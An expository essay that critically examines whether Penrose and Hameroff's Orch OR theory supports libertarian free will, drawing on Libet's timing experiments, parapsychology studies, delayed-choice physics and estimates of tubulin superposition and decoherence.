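Chance gives libertarians the open alternatives they want, but it also raises what philosophers call the luck objection. In the 500 or so replays that end at the concert, Nora has the same memories, affection for her friend and thoughts up to the last moment as in the others, so nothing about her explains why she kept the promise rather than going to the concert. If her loyalty gave the promise a 90% chance, her character would explain why she keeps it in about 900 of 1,000 replays, but not why a particular replay is one of the 900.

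Penrose seems to take this seriously. He told Nautilus that, as things stand, the choices look random, and then asked, "But free will, is that random?" By contrast, *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) suggests that free will may require true randomness and presents Orch OR as a way for the brain to have it. Hameroff himself claims that the choices are not random.

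That claim goes beyond step 2 and depends on undiscovered physics. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge that even the moment of collapse is random in the current version of the theory. If the chance of collapse doesn't depend on how long a superposition has already lasted, about one in twenty superpositions with an average lifetime of 25 milliseconds would last longer than 75 milliseconds. If Nora's leaning was changing, the moment of collapse would affect her odds. Hameroff and Penrose also accept that entanglement with the surroundings would add randomness to the result and completely mask any non-random influence. A choice that wasn't random would therefore need both a new physical law and a well-isolated quantum state in the brain.

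### Kane and Balaguer on undetermined choice

Some libertarians accept that chance plays a part in choices but deny that this makes the choices a matter of luck. The philosopher Robert Kane holds that much of what people do follows from the characters they already have. He finds undetermined freedom in "self-forming actions", the hard choices that help to make people who they are. In such a choice, he thinks, a person is trying to do two incompatible things at once. Nora is trying both to be loyal and to do what she would most enjoy. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane compares this to a man who tries to smash a glass table with his arm. Even if it was undetermined whether the table would break, the man is responsible when it does.

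Two superposed patterns in Nora's brain somewhat resemble Kane's two efforts. But Orch OR's long-standing estimate is about 40 conscious moments a second, or some 2.3 million in a 16-hour waking day, and hardly any of these could be self-forming. On Kane's view, the conflict between a person's reasons makes a choice free, and a collapse at most leaves open how that conflict ends. The man in the table example was also trying to do only one thing, whereas Nora was trying to do two, so a critic can still say it was luck which one she did.

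Balaguer (2009), in *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, starts from what he calls torn decisions, in which a person has reasons for two or more options, has no view about which is best, and chooses without resolving the conflict. Torn decisions certainly exist, because Balaguer defines them by how they feel, whereas Kane's self-forming actions are free by definition and so may not exist. It is an open question whether any torn decisions are undetermined.

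Balaguer holds that Nora's choice can be free even if it is determined that she will decide on Friday and will choose between these two options, but which one she chooses must be undetermined. Since her reasons favour neither, each option must have a roughly even chance at the moment of choice, and nothing else, such as an unconscious compulsion or an earlier event in her brain, may influence the result. Balaguer argues that a choice of this kind is the person's own, because she makes it consciously and nothing else makes it for her. He therefore thinks the right kind of indeterminacy guarantees control, whereas the luck objection assumes that indeterminacy destroys it. He takes decisions to be events in the brain, so he doesn't appeal to a soul. He concludes that nobody has a good argument for or against the view that such choices exist, and that only empirical work could settle whether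 they do.

Balaguer's defence is a problem for Hameroff because it works best with the randomness that Hameroff wants to avoid. If ordinary quantum chance gives Nora's options even odds and nothing else influences her choice, she meets Balaguer's condition. If some further influence raises the chance of keeping the promise to 60%, her choice is only partly undetermined, and at 100% it is fully determined. A non-computable influence on the collapse would therefore make her less free by Balaguer's standard. His defence also doesn't depend on gravity, because any theory in which real chance affects decisions would do.

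### If space-time geometry steers the choice

Hameroff attributes the non-random part of a choice to "non-computable values" in space-time geometry, at a scale far smaller than any particle. It isn't obvious why such an influence would count as Nora's own control. He could reply that the geometry isn't outside her, because in Penrose's theory each superposed pattern in her brain has its own space-time curvature.

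Whether that reply works depends on what the influence responds to. If it responds only to the pattern of matter in Nora's brain, which includes her memories and concerns, the same Nora would always make the same choice, and her character might well explain it. Compatibilists defend this kind of freedom, and they would accept it under a computable law too. But if the fine structure of space-time varies from place to place and affects the result, moving her chair by a millimetre might have sent her to the concert. The chair's location would then be the cause of the difference.

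The influence makes more sense in mathematics, where Penrose first proposed it. A law that favoured true answers would help a mathematician find them, and she would have little reason to think it took away her freedom. Nora's question may have no correct answer for a law to favour. If it does have one, perhaps because promises matter more than concerts, a law that led her to it would resemble good judgement. But if freedom consists in responding to good reasons, her choice can be free even if it is determined or a computer could simulate it.

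### Whether the collapse is the choosing

It may be a mistake to ask what made the collapse turn out as it did and whether that was Nora, because the question assumes that the collapse happens first and causes her choice. In Orch OR an organised collapse *is* a conscious moment, so Hameroff can say that this collapse is her act of choosing, described in physical terms. Balaguer's view that decisions are brain events allows a similar answer.

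This is a good answer to the complaint that a microscopic event decided for her, but it doesn't remove the difference between the replays. Nora still chooses the promise in about 500 of them and the concert in the other 500, though she was identical in all of them until then. A libertarian can say that "because she had promised" explains what Nora did, and that we don't owe anyone a further explanation of why she did this *rather than* the other. A critic will say that control over a choice should make that difference. The libertarian seems right that Nora isn't a bystander. Both options were really open to her, as they wouldn't have been under a deterministic law, but nothing here shows that she has more control than she would under such a law.

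If a collapse could be a choice simply because no algorithm fixed its outcome, far too many things would make choices. Penrose told Nautilus about a speck of dust that is in two places at once and soon ends up in one of them. He wondered whether the universe or the speck makes this choice. "Maybe it's a free choice", he said. "I have no idea." Step 2 is as true of the speck as it is of Nora's brain. Hameroff and Penrose distinguish the two by their organisation, since the speck has no memories and processes no information. But compatibilists also appeal to memories and reasons, and a brain could have them without any collapse.

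*Quantum randomness and free will* (2010) gives free will a larger role, proposing that it could itself be the mechanism of collapse. The paper holds that genuine free will needs indeterminism in the world itself, so it cannot exist under many worlds or Bohm's theory. Penrose would reject the proposed mechanism because in his theory gravity causes collapse in both brains and dust.

*How Free Will Could Will* (2012) uses a different gap in quantum theory. An electron with spin up is also in a superposition of spin left and spin right, so a theory of collapse has to specify the set of alternatives, called the basis, from which the outcome comes. The essay argues that in systems with several parts the basis can be ambiguous, that quantum mechanics gives no probabilities for it, and that choosing it is a "primitive act of free will". This has the advantage of leaving the Born rule unchanged.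 However, Nora could choose only that the alternatives are the promise and the concert, and which of them happened would still be random, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Penrose also hopes that gravity will determine which states can survive a collapse, which would remove the ambiguity.

The wish to save free will is a poor reason to accept any of these theories. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a sceptical review by physicists, says that the "mere wish that gravity could leave a loophole for free will" is not a strong argument for Penrose and Hameroff's hypothesis. This criticism applies to anyone who adopts Orch OR for that reason, but not to Penrose's main case, which rests on Gödel's theorem and the measurement problem.

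### What backward settling adds

Penrose said in the 2023 interview that when a ping-pong player decides between two superposed shots, "it retroactively goes back". Suppose Nora's superposition lasted 25 milliseconds. After the collapse, her classical history is one that was heading towards the promise for that whole time. On Penrose's account, her later choice determined that earlier state, so the state did not constrain the choice, even though someone who learned of it afterwards might conclude that her brain had decided before she did.

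This removes one possible threat to freedom, but only for those 25 milliseconds. Nora's upbringing, her promise and her thoughts earlier that evening were settled before the superposition began, and every replay starts from them. If a deterministic law governs the collapse, that older past still fixes what she does, whether or not the law is computable. If chance governs it, she still keeps the promise in only about half of the replays. Backward settling explains when the result of her choice became part of history, but not why she chose as she did. Penrose's remark about the ping-pong player doesn't explain the player's choice either, since it begins with the player deciding.

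Hameroff also contrasts a universe that unfolds, in which he thinks free will is possible, with a "block universe" in which past, present and future all exist and our actions are predetermined. But a block universe need not be deterministic. It could contain Nora's choice on Friday even if nothing earlier fixed it. Penrose's backward step fits this picture quite naturally, because in it a later event helps explain an earlier one.

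Aaronson lets backward explanation reach much further. In his theory, a person's choice can help to explain tiny quantum facts about the distant past, instead of those facts determining the choice. Two rules prevent contradictions:

- A later event can settle an earlier fact only if nobody could have learned that fact without risking a disturbance to the system.
- An earlier fact that a later event settles can't go on to cause anything else.

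Aaronson admits that he simply imposes the first rule. He defends the second with the no-cloning theorem, under which nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. If an earlier quantum fact could be tied both to a later choice and, separately, to some other visible event, the choice and the event would together amount to a copy of that fact.

The history that Penrose assigns to a superposed body satisfies the first rule, provided the body's gravity doesn't reveal early which branch survives. Hameroff's account of voluntary action breaks both rules. He proposes that a conscious intention to move a finger could start the brain activity that prepares the movement, even though that activity begins several hundred milliseconds earlier. Electrodes on the scalp can record the activity without significantly disturbing it, and the activity is supposed to cause the movement.

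## The timing of conscious decisions and the claim of backward influence in the brain

Hameroff uses his claim that an intention can start earlier brain activity to answer a puzzle about timing. Signs of conscious perception appear in the brain 150 to 500 milliseconds after something reaches the senses, but people often respond within about 100 milliseconds. In one of Hameroff's examples, the brain response that goes with consciously recognising a spoken word comes about 400 milliseconds after the sound, but listeners grasp the meaning and start to respond after only 200. In another, tennis players have to start returning a fast serve before they could have consciously seen the ball leave the racket. If awareness regularly comes after the response, it can't guide the response, and the feeling of conscious control looks like an illusion.

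Awareness could still guide fast action in advance. A player can consciously decide before the serve to return it down the line and leave the stroke to practised reflexes. Choices that people seem to make consciously in the last fraction of a second are harder to explain this way.

### Libet's experiment on movement

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that electrodes on the scalp pick up before a spontaneous movement. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, compared its onset with the moment at which people felt the wish to move. The procedure was as follows:

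1. A participant watches a spot revolve quickly around a clock face.
2. The participant moves a finger or wrist whenever the urge comes, without planning the moment.
3. Afterwards the participant reports where the spot was when the wish to move first appeared.
4. After 40 such movements, the experimenters line up the scalp recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before unplanned movements, and the reported wish to move came about 200 milliseconds before them, a gap of about 350 milliseconds. In a control test, participants used the same clock to time a pulse on the skin, and correcting for their errors widened the gap to about 400 milliseconds. Libet concluded that the brain starts voluntary acts unconsciously. According to Closer To Truth's *Libet's Mind Time*, he thought the conscious will could still veto the movement.

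The reported times are less exact than they look. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) reviews more than a century of experiments with such clocks. People tend to remember a moving pointer as further along than it was, and they report later times when the pointer moves faster. Experimenters can measure the error in the reported time of a sound or a key press, but nobody can independently check when an intention occurred. When experimenters interrupt people at random and ask whether they are preparing to move, the answers place the intention one to two seconds before the movement, earlier than many readiness potentials begin. However, the question may disturb the preparation.

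Before each trial began, the participants had also agreed to move. *The performance of mind* argues that they had therefore already made the conscious decision to act, and that only their awareness of its exact timing came late. This is a fair point about the decision to move, but Libet was asking what determined when they moved.

### Libet's experiment on touch

Libet's work on movement grew out of earlier experiments with patients who were awake during brain surgery. When he stimulated the part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the hand, the pulses had to continue for up to half a second for the patients to feel anything, whereas a short pulse on the skin was enough. Libet, Wright and colleagues (1979), in *Subjective Referral of the Timing for a Conscious Sensory Experience*, took the cortical result as a sign that any conscious touch needs up to about half a second of brain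 activity, which they called "neuronal adequacy".

They then asked patients to compare the timing of two sensations. A skin pulse delivered as a cortical train began felt earlier than the sensation from the cortex. If both sensations needed half a second, they would be expected to feel simultaneous. The two did feel simultaneous when they applied the train instead to the medial lemniscus, a bundle of nerves that carries touch signals towards the cortex, although this train also had to be long.

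Pulses to the skin or the lemniscus produce a sharp early response in the cortex, about 30 milliseconds after a touch on the hand, but pulses applied directly to the cortex don't. Libet inferred that awareness of a touch takes half a second to develop and that the brain then dates the experience back to the early response, which he called backward referral. On the usual reading, the experience happens late but seems to have happened early. Penrose and the neurophysiologist John Eccles considered more radical readings, which might involve physical time itself or a non-physical mind.

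### What Penrose and Hameroff propose

Penrose believes that fast choices can be conscious. He gives the example of playing ping-pong, where he thinks he consciously chooses between two shots in "far less than half a second". If the two shots are in superposition in his brain, his choice would retroactively determine which one was under way. He did not say how much time this would gain.

Hameroff puts the backward influence at "hundreds of milliseconds". That would be enough for the intention in Libet's movement experiment to start the readiness potential, which Hameroff regards as preparation that the finger needs. As evidence for backward influence in the brain, he cites Libet's work on touch, experiments in parapsychology, and delayed-choice experiments in physics.

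### Ordinary explanations of the touch experiment

Libet's argument depends on assuming that a pulse to the skin takes as long to reach awareness as a train of pulses to the cortex. Patricia Churchland challenged this in 1981. She asked nine people to say "go" as soon as they felt a touch, and they did so after 358 milliseconds on average. Because speaking also takes time, she argued that they must have felt the touch well before half a second had passed. Libet could reply that they spoke before they were aware of the touch, but that would mean the instruction to wait until they felt it had made no difference.

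Susan Pockett objected that direct stimulation of the cortex is highly abnormal. As Han and colleagues explain, a touch reaches the cortex in an organised spatial pattern that starts in the skin, which an electrode on the cortex can't reproduce. The half-second might therefore be the time the brain takes to make sense of a strange input. If a skin pulse reaches awareness after, say, 150 milliseconds and the cortical train after 500, the skin pulse will feel earlier because the person becomes aware of it first.

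The lemniscus results are harder to explain this way, because stimulation there also needed a long train of pulses. Gomes (2002) points out that each pulse to the lemniscus produces its own response in the cortex, whereas direct stimulation of the cortex does not produce such responses. Signals through the lemniscus may therefore reach awareness sooner. Libet replied that any stimulus just strong enough to be felt should have the same remaining delay, but Gomes calls that assumption unwarranted. No experiment described here measured when the sensations occurred, so the data fit either view.

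Hameroff writes that the patients used Libet's moving clock and reported the touch almost immediately, but the clock comes from Libet's later work on movement. The physicist Erich Harth, who drew Penrose's attention to the touch experiment, made a similar mistake in a graph that seemed to show retroactive awareness. Dennis Pearl, the statistician on Libet's team, examined the graph in 2023 and noticed that its timescale came from the clock. He said the experimenters had timed the stimuli precisely in 1979, but not the patients' responses. Without those response times, the experiment shows which sensation seemed earlier but gives no evidence that awareness occurred at 30 milliseconds.

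Hameroff also discusses the colour phi illusion. A red spot flashes on the left of a screen, and then a green spot flashes on the right. Observers see a single spot move across and turn green halfway, seemingly before the green spot has flashed. If the second spot is unexpectedly red, they see the spot stay red all the way. Hameroff suggests that information about the second flash travels back in time. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne gave a simpler explanation in 1992. Once both flashes have arrived, the brain can work out what happened and represent the colour change as having occurred between them. The time at which the brain represents an event can differ from the time it assigns to that event.

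Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that, over such short intervals, there is no fact about whether the brain revised an experience or a memory of it. Hameroff instead attributes to Dennett the view that people see one thing and then misremember it. One can reject Dennett and Kinsbourne's philosophical claim and still accept that a delay explains the illusion. The illusion would be evidence for backward influence only if observers could report the second colour before the second flash, and they can't.

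### Presentiment and Bem's experiments

Some parapsychologists report that people react to pictures they have not yet seen. In these "presentiment" experiments, a computer shows calm and emotional pictures in random order while electrodes measure the skin's electrical response, which changes with sweating. Hameroff cites reports that the response before emotional pictures differed from the response before calm ones, half a second to two seconds before the picture appeared. Julia Mossbridge and two colleagues pooled 26 such studies in 2012 and found a small average effect.

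One ordinary explanation is that people grow tense after a run of calm pictures because they think an emotional one is due. This can look like foresight even when every picture is random. Suppose each participant sees two pictures, each equally likely to be calm or emotional, and becomes one unit tenser after a calm one. Someone who sees a calm picture and then an emotional one is one unit tenser before the emotional picture than before the calm one. Someone who sees them in the opposite order is equally tense before both, and participants who see two pictures of the same kind provide no comparison. The average difference is half a unit, which looks like foresight. Mossbridge and her colleagues argued that expectation was not enough to explain their result, but unpublished failures and flexible methods of analysis could also have contributed.

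In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, in a leading journal. Eight gave statistically significant results. In the first experiment, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the curtain only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, they were right about 53% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance.

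Other researchers ran much larger tests. Jeff Galak and three colleagues (2012) repeated Bem's experiments on memory, in which people supposedly recall words better if they practise them *after* the test. Over seven experiments with 3,289 participants, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues (2023) repeated the curtain experiment in ten laboratories, using a design that both believers and sceptics had approved beforehand. In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time. The standard error for that many trials is about 0.26 percentage points, so a true rate of 53% would have been obvious. In 2015, Bem and three colleagues had pooled 90 experiments and found a small positive effect, but pooling does not remove any bias caused by selective reporting in the original studies. The test by Kekecs and colleagues is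 better evidence because it avoided that problem.

A real presentiment effect would also be too strong for Hameroff's purposes. If a person's skin response revealed that a violent picture would appear in two seconds, an experimenter could read the meter and swap the picture. The reading would then be a message from the future, and Hameroff agrees that quantum information cannot carry such a message on its own.

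### Delayed-choice experiments

John Wheeler proposed delayed-choice experiments, in which the decision about what to measure comes after the particle has passed the point where it seems to have behaved as either a wave or a particle. Hameroff's main example is a more recent experiment by Xiao-Song Ma and colleagues in Vienna. They prepared two entangled pairs of photons, sent one photon of each pair to Alice's and Bob's detectors, and sent the other two to a third station, Victor. Victor's station could measure its two photons jointly or separately, and the choice came after Alice's and Bob's results were recorded. With a joint measurement, Alice's and Bob's photons turned out to have been entangled, although they had never interacted.

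Spins show how this works. Suppose each pair starts in the singlet state. Victor's joint measurement has four equally likely results, and each one goes with a different pattern in the earlier records:

| Victor's joint result | Alice and Bob both measured up–down | Both measured left–right | Both measured front–back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Opposite | Opposite | Opposite |
| Second | Opposite | Same | Same |
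| Third | Same | Opposite | Same |
| Fourth | Same | Same | Opposite |
| All runs together | Half opposite | Half opposite | Half opposite |

In the complete records, Alice's and Bob's results match half the time along every axis, as they would if Victor had measured his particles separately or thrown them away. The correlations appear only after someone uses the results of Victor's joint measurement to sort the runs into four groups. If Victor measures his particles separately, sorting the runs by his results produces groups that show no entanglement. Neither choice alters an entry that Alice or Bob has already made.

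Someone who believes in backward influence for other reasons can say that Victor's choice affected the particles before Alice and Bob measured them, but the experiment doesn't require that interpretation. Anton Zeilinger, the senior physicist on the team, said that quantum mechanics can "mimic" an influence on the past within a naive classical view.

Hameroff adds that conscious choices can affect past events that nobody has consciously observed. But a random-number generator made Victor's choices in the Vienna experiment, and quantum theory predicts the same results even if Alice and Bob read theirs immediately. The condition that nobody has observed the events also fits badly with Penrose's theory, in which a heavy enough detector collapses the state whether or not anyone looks.

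### How scientists now explain the readiness potential

Hameroff's account of movement assumes that something has to start the readiness potential half a second or more before the movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that nothing in particular does. In their model, activity x in the brain's movement system drifts up and down at random, and a movement follows when x crosses a threshold. In each short time step dt it changes by

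dx = (I − kx)dt + c ε√dt,

where I is a weak, steady push towards moving, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, c is the strength of the noise and ε is a fresh random number. The values that fitted the participants' waiting times were I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. The push alone would bring x to I/k = 0.22 and leave it there, so the person would never move. The noise typically shifts x by about c/√(2k) = 0.1 in either direction, which is enough to carry it over the threshold sooner or later.

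Experimenters obtain a readiness potential by averaging recordings of the seconds before each movement. Every recording ends with x at the threshold, and because x changes gradually, it was usually fairly high just before. The average therefore rises smoothly towards the movement even though no event started the rise. The slope comes from selecting recordings by how they end, much as the correlations in Vienna come from sorting runs by Victor's result.

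Schurger and colleagues fitted the model to waiting times and found that the same settings also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They then interrupted participants with unpredictable clicks, which were the cue to press a button immediately. If activity drifts all the time, some clicks should arrive when it is already near the threshold, and participants should respond fastest to those. As predicted, the scalp signal had already been drifting toward a readiness potential before the fastest responses, although nobody could have been preparing for the click.

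The model changes the meaning of Libet's gap. Schurger and colleagues place the brain's commitment to move at the threshold crossing, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. On average, their participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before moving. If the earlier drift isn't a decision, the feeling of deciding comes at about the same time as the brain's decision, and there is little delay for backward influence to remove. A person might also still stop the movement after the process leading to it has begun.

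Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, tested whether the early build-up reflects a conscious intention. They played a tone at random moments and told 24 students to hold still when they heard it and then say whether they had been preparing to move. The analysis used the 20 students who showed a clear readiness potential. The signal before the tone was the same whether they said yes or no, and the data favoured no difference over a difference by about eleven to one. A clear build-up preceded the tone only when the tone came too late for the student to stop. Of the models the experimenters compared, random accumulation fitted best, assuming that people answer by checking which way the activity moves just after the tone.

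The model is not yet established. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, regard the evidence for random fluctuations as indirect. Other researchers have found that brain activity varies less from trial to trial before spontaneous actions, and the model reproduces this only if the noise also decreases. Even so, Hameroff's proposal works only if the readiness potential is a distinct process that an intention sets off, and the newer experiments make that less likely.

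Recordings from inside the brain also link intention to a late stage of the process. EPFL's *Primary motor cortex and free will* reports that individual neurons in the motor cortex fired when a participant reported feeling the intention to move. From trial to trial, the strength of their activity varied with the time of the feeling. This links the feeling to neural activity at the time it seems to occur, but doesn't show whether the feeling causes anything.

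Finger movements at arbitrary moments may also be a poor guide to decisions that matter. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues asked people to choose which of two charities should receive a donation. The usual readiness potential appeared when the choice made no difference to the outcome, but was absent when the choice decided where up to $1,000 would go. Nora's choice between a promise and a concert also has real consequences, so Libet's gap might not arise for it.

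### How far back a collapse could reach

Penrose has suggested two limits on backward influence. He hasn't applied them to the brain himself, so the figures here are an inference from his published argument and the usual numbers in Orch OR. For entangled particles, the influence reaches back to the past light cone of the measurement. Light crosses 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain, in half a nanosecond, so within the brain the influence would reach back about that far. For a single superposed body, the influence reaches back to the start of the superposition, which in Orch OR is usually 25 milliseconds before the collapse.

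| Limit on the influence | Reach | Compared with Libet's 350 ms gap |
|---|---|---|
| Past light cone across 15 cm | 0.5 nanoseconds | 700 million times too short |
| Start of a 25 ms superposition | 25 ms | 14 times too short |
| Start of a 500 ms superposition | 500 ms | Long enough |

Fourteen collapses in a row would not extend the backward influence across the whole gap. Hameroff says that the result of each conscious moment sets the starting conditions for the next. If so, each superposition begins from a state that an earlier collapse has already made definite, and a later collapse can't settle that state again.

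If a superposition lasted 500 milliseconds and collapsed when the participant felt the intention to move, 200 milliseconds before moving, it would have begun 700 milliseconds before the movement, early enough to precede the readiness potential. But the person would then have two conscious moments a second instead of 40. By Penrose's formula, a superposition that lasts twenty times longer has a gravitational self-energy twenty times smaller. Hameroff takes that energy to measure the intensity of the experience, so the moment of decision would be a twentieth as intense as an ordinary one.

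The superposition would also have to survive the experiment. One branch would contain a readiness potential and the other would not, so the recording equipment would soon be in two states too. If a one-gram chart pen moved a millimetre in only one branch, Penrose's formula implies that the superposition would end in less than a billionth of a second. The readiness potential would then be definite well before the intention. Libet's recordings would be no evidence for long superpositions if these occurred only when nobody was recording.

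Ping-pong leads to the same difficulty. If Penrose made his conscious choice after his hand had begun the stroke, his hand would have to be in a superposition of two strokes until he chose. For a hand modelled as a 0.4-kilogram sphere of water, the formula gives the superposition a lifetime of less than a millisecond once the two positions differ by more than about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² metres, a small fraction of the width of an atom. The collapse therefore has to come before the hand moves noticeably. A conscious choice at that collapse would be early enough to guide the stroke without any backward influence, but any later choice would come after the stroke was already settled.

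Penrose's other suggestion, that conscious experience takes place in quantum reality, might avoid this. A player could then be conscious throughout the superposition. But that would change Orch OR, in which the collapse is the conscious moment, and the experience could still begin earlier only by the length of the superposition.

### Starting a readiness potential without a message

Even with enough time, the influence would have to change how neurons behave. Because of no-signalling, a later measurement can't change the odds of anything observable earlier, including a readiness potential. If later intentions started readiness potentials, these potentials would occur more often before an intention than they otherwise would, and their rate would give an observer information about the future.

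Hameroff accepts that quantum information can't carry a message by itself, but replies that it can influence ordinary signals when combined with them. His model is quantum teleportation, in which Alice transfers the state of a particle to Bob. She measures the particle jointly with her half of an entangled pair and gets one of four results. Bob's half is then either in the right state or in one of three altered versions, but he can't tell which until Alice sends him her result by an ordinary signal. He can then correct the state if necessary.

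Teleportation achieves something that the ordinary signal could not achieve alone, so Hameroff is right that the combination is powerful. But Bob has to wait for the signal, which leaves after Alice's measurement. In the brain, an ordinary signal from a collapse 200 milliseconds before the movement would arrive too late to help the neurons that began the readiness potential 350 milliseconds before the collapse. Signals already present when the readiness potential began could take part, but they would contain no information about the coming intention.

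Hameroff also suggests that quantum information from a later collapse carries its own gravitational self-energy back in time, so that an earlier superposition reaches the threshold sooner. This would give the influence a physical effect by changing when the earlier collapse happens. But if the timing of collapses controls the firing of neurons, as Orch OR requires, an experimenter could in principle detect the change before its cause.

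To avoid paradoxes, Hameroff says that a later event can influence an earlier one only if nobody has consciously observed the earlier one's effects in the meantime. Experimenters can now make such observations. Gavenas and colleagues describe a system that predicted movements from scalp recordings about 0.6 seconds in advance, with 78% accuracy. People can usually stop a movement until about 200 milliseconds before it begins, so a computer could detect a readiness potential and tell the participant to stop before the intention to move appeared. The potential would then have occurred without the intention that supposedly started it. Hameroff could say that some other conscious moment started it, but then he would have no reason to connect the readiness potential with the intention that Libet timed.

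## Whether the brain could host these collapses, and whether they would explain consciousness

Hameroff's account of conscious choice needs large superpositions to form inside neurons and to last until gravity collapses them. He and Penrose expect this to happen in microtubules, which biologists know mainly for giving cells their shape and serving as tracks for moving material.

A microtubule is a hollow cylinder about 25 nanometres across. Its wall consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin, and each tubulin is about 8 nanometres long. A neuron contains roughly a billion tubulins. Other cells take their microtubules apart when they divide, but neurons don't divide, so their microtubules can last. Hameroff and Penrose think that the microtubules in a neuron's cell body and dendrites, the branches that receive signals, are stable enough to store and process information.

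### From tubulin to a conscious moment

In their 2014 version of Orch OR, a conscious moment comes about as follows:

1. Signals arriving at a neuron set the states of tubulins in its dendrites and cell body.
2. Each tubulin contains ring-shaped groups of atoms whose electrons can shift. The electric charge can lean one way or the other along a spiral path through the microtubule, and a tubulin can be in a superposition of both.
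3. Tubulins become entangled along a microtubule, between microtubules, and between neurons through gap junctions, which are small channels that join neighbouring cells. While the joint state evolves by the Schrödinger equation, it carries out something like a quantum computation.
4. An electron that shifts by about a nanometre moves nearby carbon nuclei by about 2.5 femtometres (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres), which is roughly the size of a nucleus. The superposition therefore contains two arrangements of mass, and E_G grows as more tubulins join.
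5. After a time of about ħ/E_G, one pattern survives. This reduction is the conscious moment.
6. The surviving pattern influences whether the neurons fire and how strong their connections become, and the cycle starts again.

On this account, when someone looks at a drawing that could be either a vase or two faces, the brain holds both readings in an unconscious superposition until it collapses and the viewer sees one of them.

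Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings from awake animals as a sign that something inside neurons affects their firing. In these recordings, the voltage needed to make a cortical neuron fire varied from one impulse to the next, which they take to mean that an unknown factor acts just before firing. But such a factor need not be in the microtubules, and nothing in the recordings suggests that it is quantum.

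The physicist Jack Tuszyński and colleagues asked how gravity could affect a protein when E_G is so small. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, it is about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, a trillionth of the energy of random thermal motion at body temperature. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G measures an uncertainty in energy, which sets how long the superposition lasts, and that it doesn't push anything. This answers the objection, because the two patterns already differ in where their electric charge is, and that difference could affect a neuron once one pattern is left. The remaining difficulty is keeping the superposition intact until then.

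### How many tubulins a collapse needs

Hameroff and Penrose estimate the number of tubulins by treating each carbon nucleus as a sphere of radius a = 2.5 femtometres that moves by more than its own radius. Each nucleus of mass m then contributes about

Gm²/a ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ joules.

Dividing the required 4 × 10⁻³³ joules by this gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin has the mass of roughly 9,000 carbon nuclei, so the collapse requires about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose's figure is 2 × 10¹⁰, which is close enough for an estimate this rough. If 0.1% of the tubulins in each neuron take part, their figure corresponds to 20,000 neurons. Hameroff and Penrose point out that other researchers have estimated that between 10,000 and 100,000 neurons are active in a conscious thought.

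| Time to collapse | Tubulins needed | Neurons, if 0.1% of their tubulins take part |
|---|---|---|
| 500 milliseconds | 10⁹ | 1,000 |
| 25 milliseconds | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 20,000 |
| 10 nanoseconds | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 50 billion |

The last row follows from a change Hameroff and Penrose proposed in 2014 to avoid relying on long-lived superpositions. Two vibrations with slightly different frequencies produce a slower pulse, or beat, as two slightly mistuned strings do. Vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would beat 40 times a second, the rhythm of brain activity they associate with consciousness. Each superposition would need to last only about a ten-millionth of a second or less.

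A collapse that takes 10 nanoseconds would require a much larger superposition. Hameroff and Penrose put it at a billion neurons, one per cent of the brain, but at 0.1% participation it would take half of the brain's 100 billion neurons. It also becomes unclear what a conscious moment is, because if these moments come 40 times a second, each can't simply be a 10-nanosecond collapse. The backward influence would shrink to 10 nanoseconds too.

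A more basic difficulty is that the estimate treats nuclei as if they had sharp positions. Penrose's own method spreads each nucleus out, by about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in a cold germanium crystal, which is 2,000 times the displacement that Hameroff and Penrose assume. Two such blurred nuclei, 2.5 femtometres apart, overlap almost completely, and so E_G almost vanishes. For a displacement d much smaller than the spread R, each nucleus contributes only about

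Gm²d²/(2R³).

With the germanium figure, a collapse after 25 milliseconds would need about 3 × 10²⁰ tubulins. The whole brain contains about 10²⁰, and nuclei in warm protein are unlikely to have sharper positions than those in a cold crystal. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge "a large uncertainty" about how spread out the nuclei are, but still base their count on the nuclear radius. If the spread is anywhere near as large as in germanium, the theory fails on Penrose's own formula, whether or not such a superposition could survive.

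Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues, including Diósi, made a related argument in 2022 from the Gran Sasso search for collapse radiation. McQueen reports that they found a collapse after 25 milliseconds would need 4 × 10²³ tubulins, 4,000 times as many as the brain has. The reason is the same, as Diósi's model must smear out mass even more widely to fit the search's results. The XENONnT bound raises the number further.

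McQueen accepts this result but points out that it refutes a version of Orch OR nobody had advocated. That version uses Diósi's equation for collapse, which Penrose rejects. Versions based on other collapse theories might also survive. However, the calculation with germanium's spread doesn't use Diósi's equation, so rejecting that equation doesn't answer it.

Orch OR would need fewer tubulins if the nuclei moved further. Early versions of the theory achieved this by having each protein change shape, but Hameroff and Penrose have since dropped that idea for chemical reasons. Larger movements also make it easier for the surroundings to destroy a superposition.

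### How long a superposition could last in a cell

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a superposition of neural states would last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A superposition of firing and not firing would therefore put a million ions on both sides at once, and collisions with other ions and water would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

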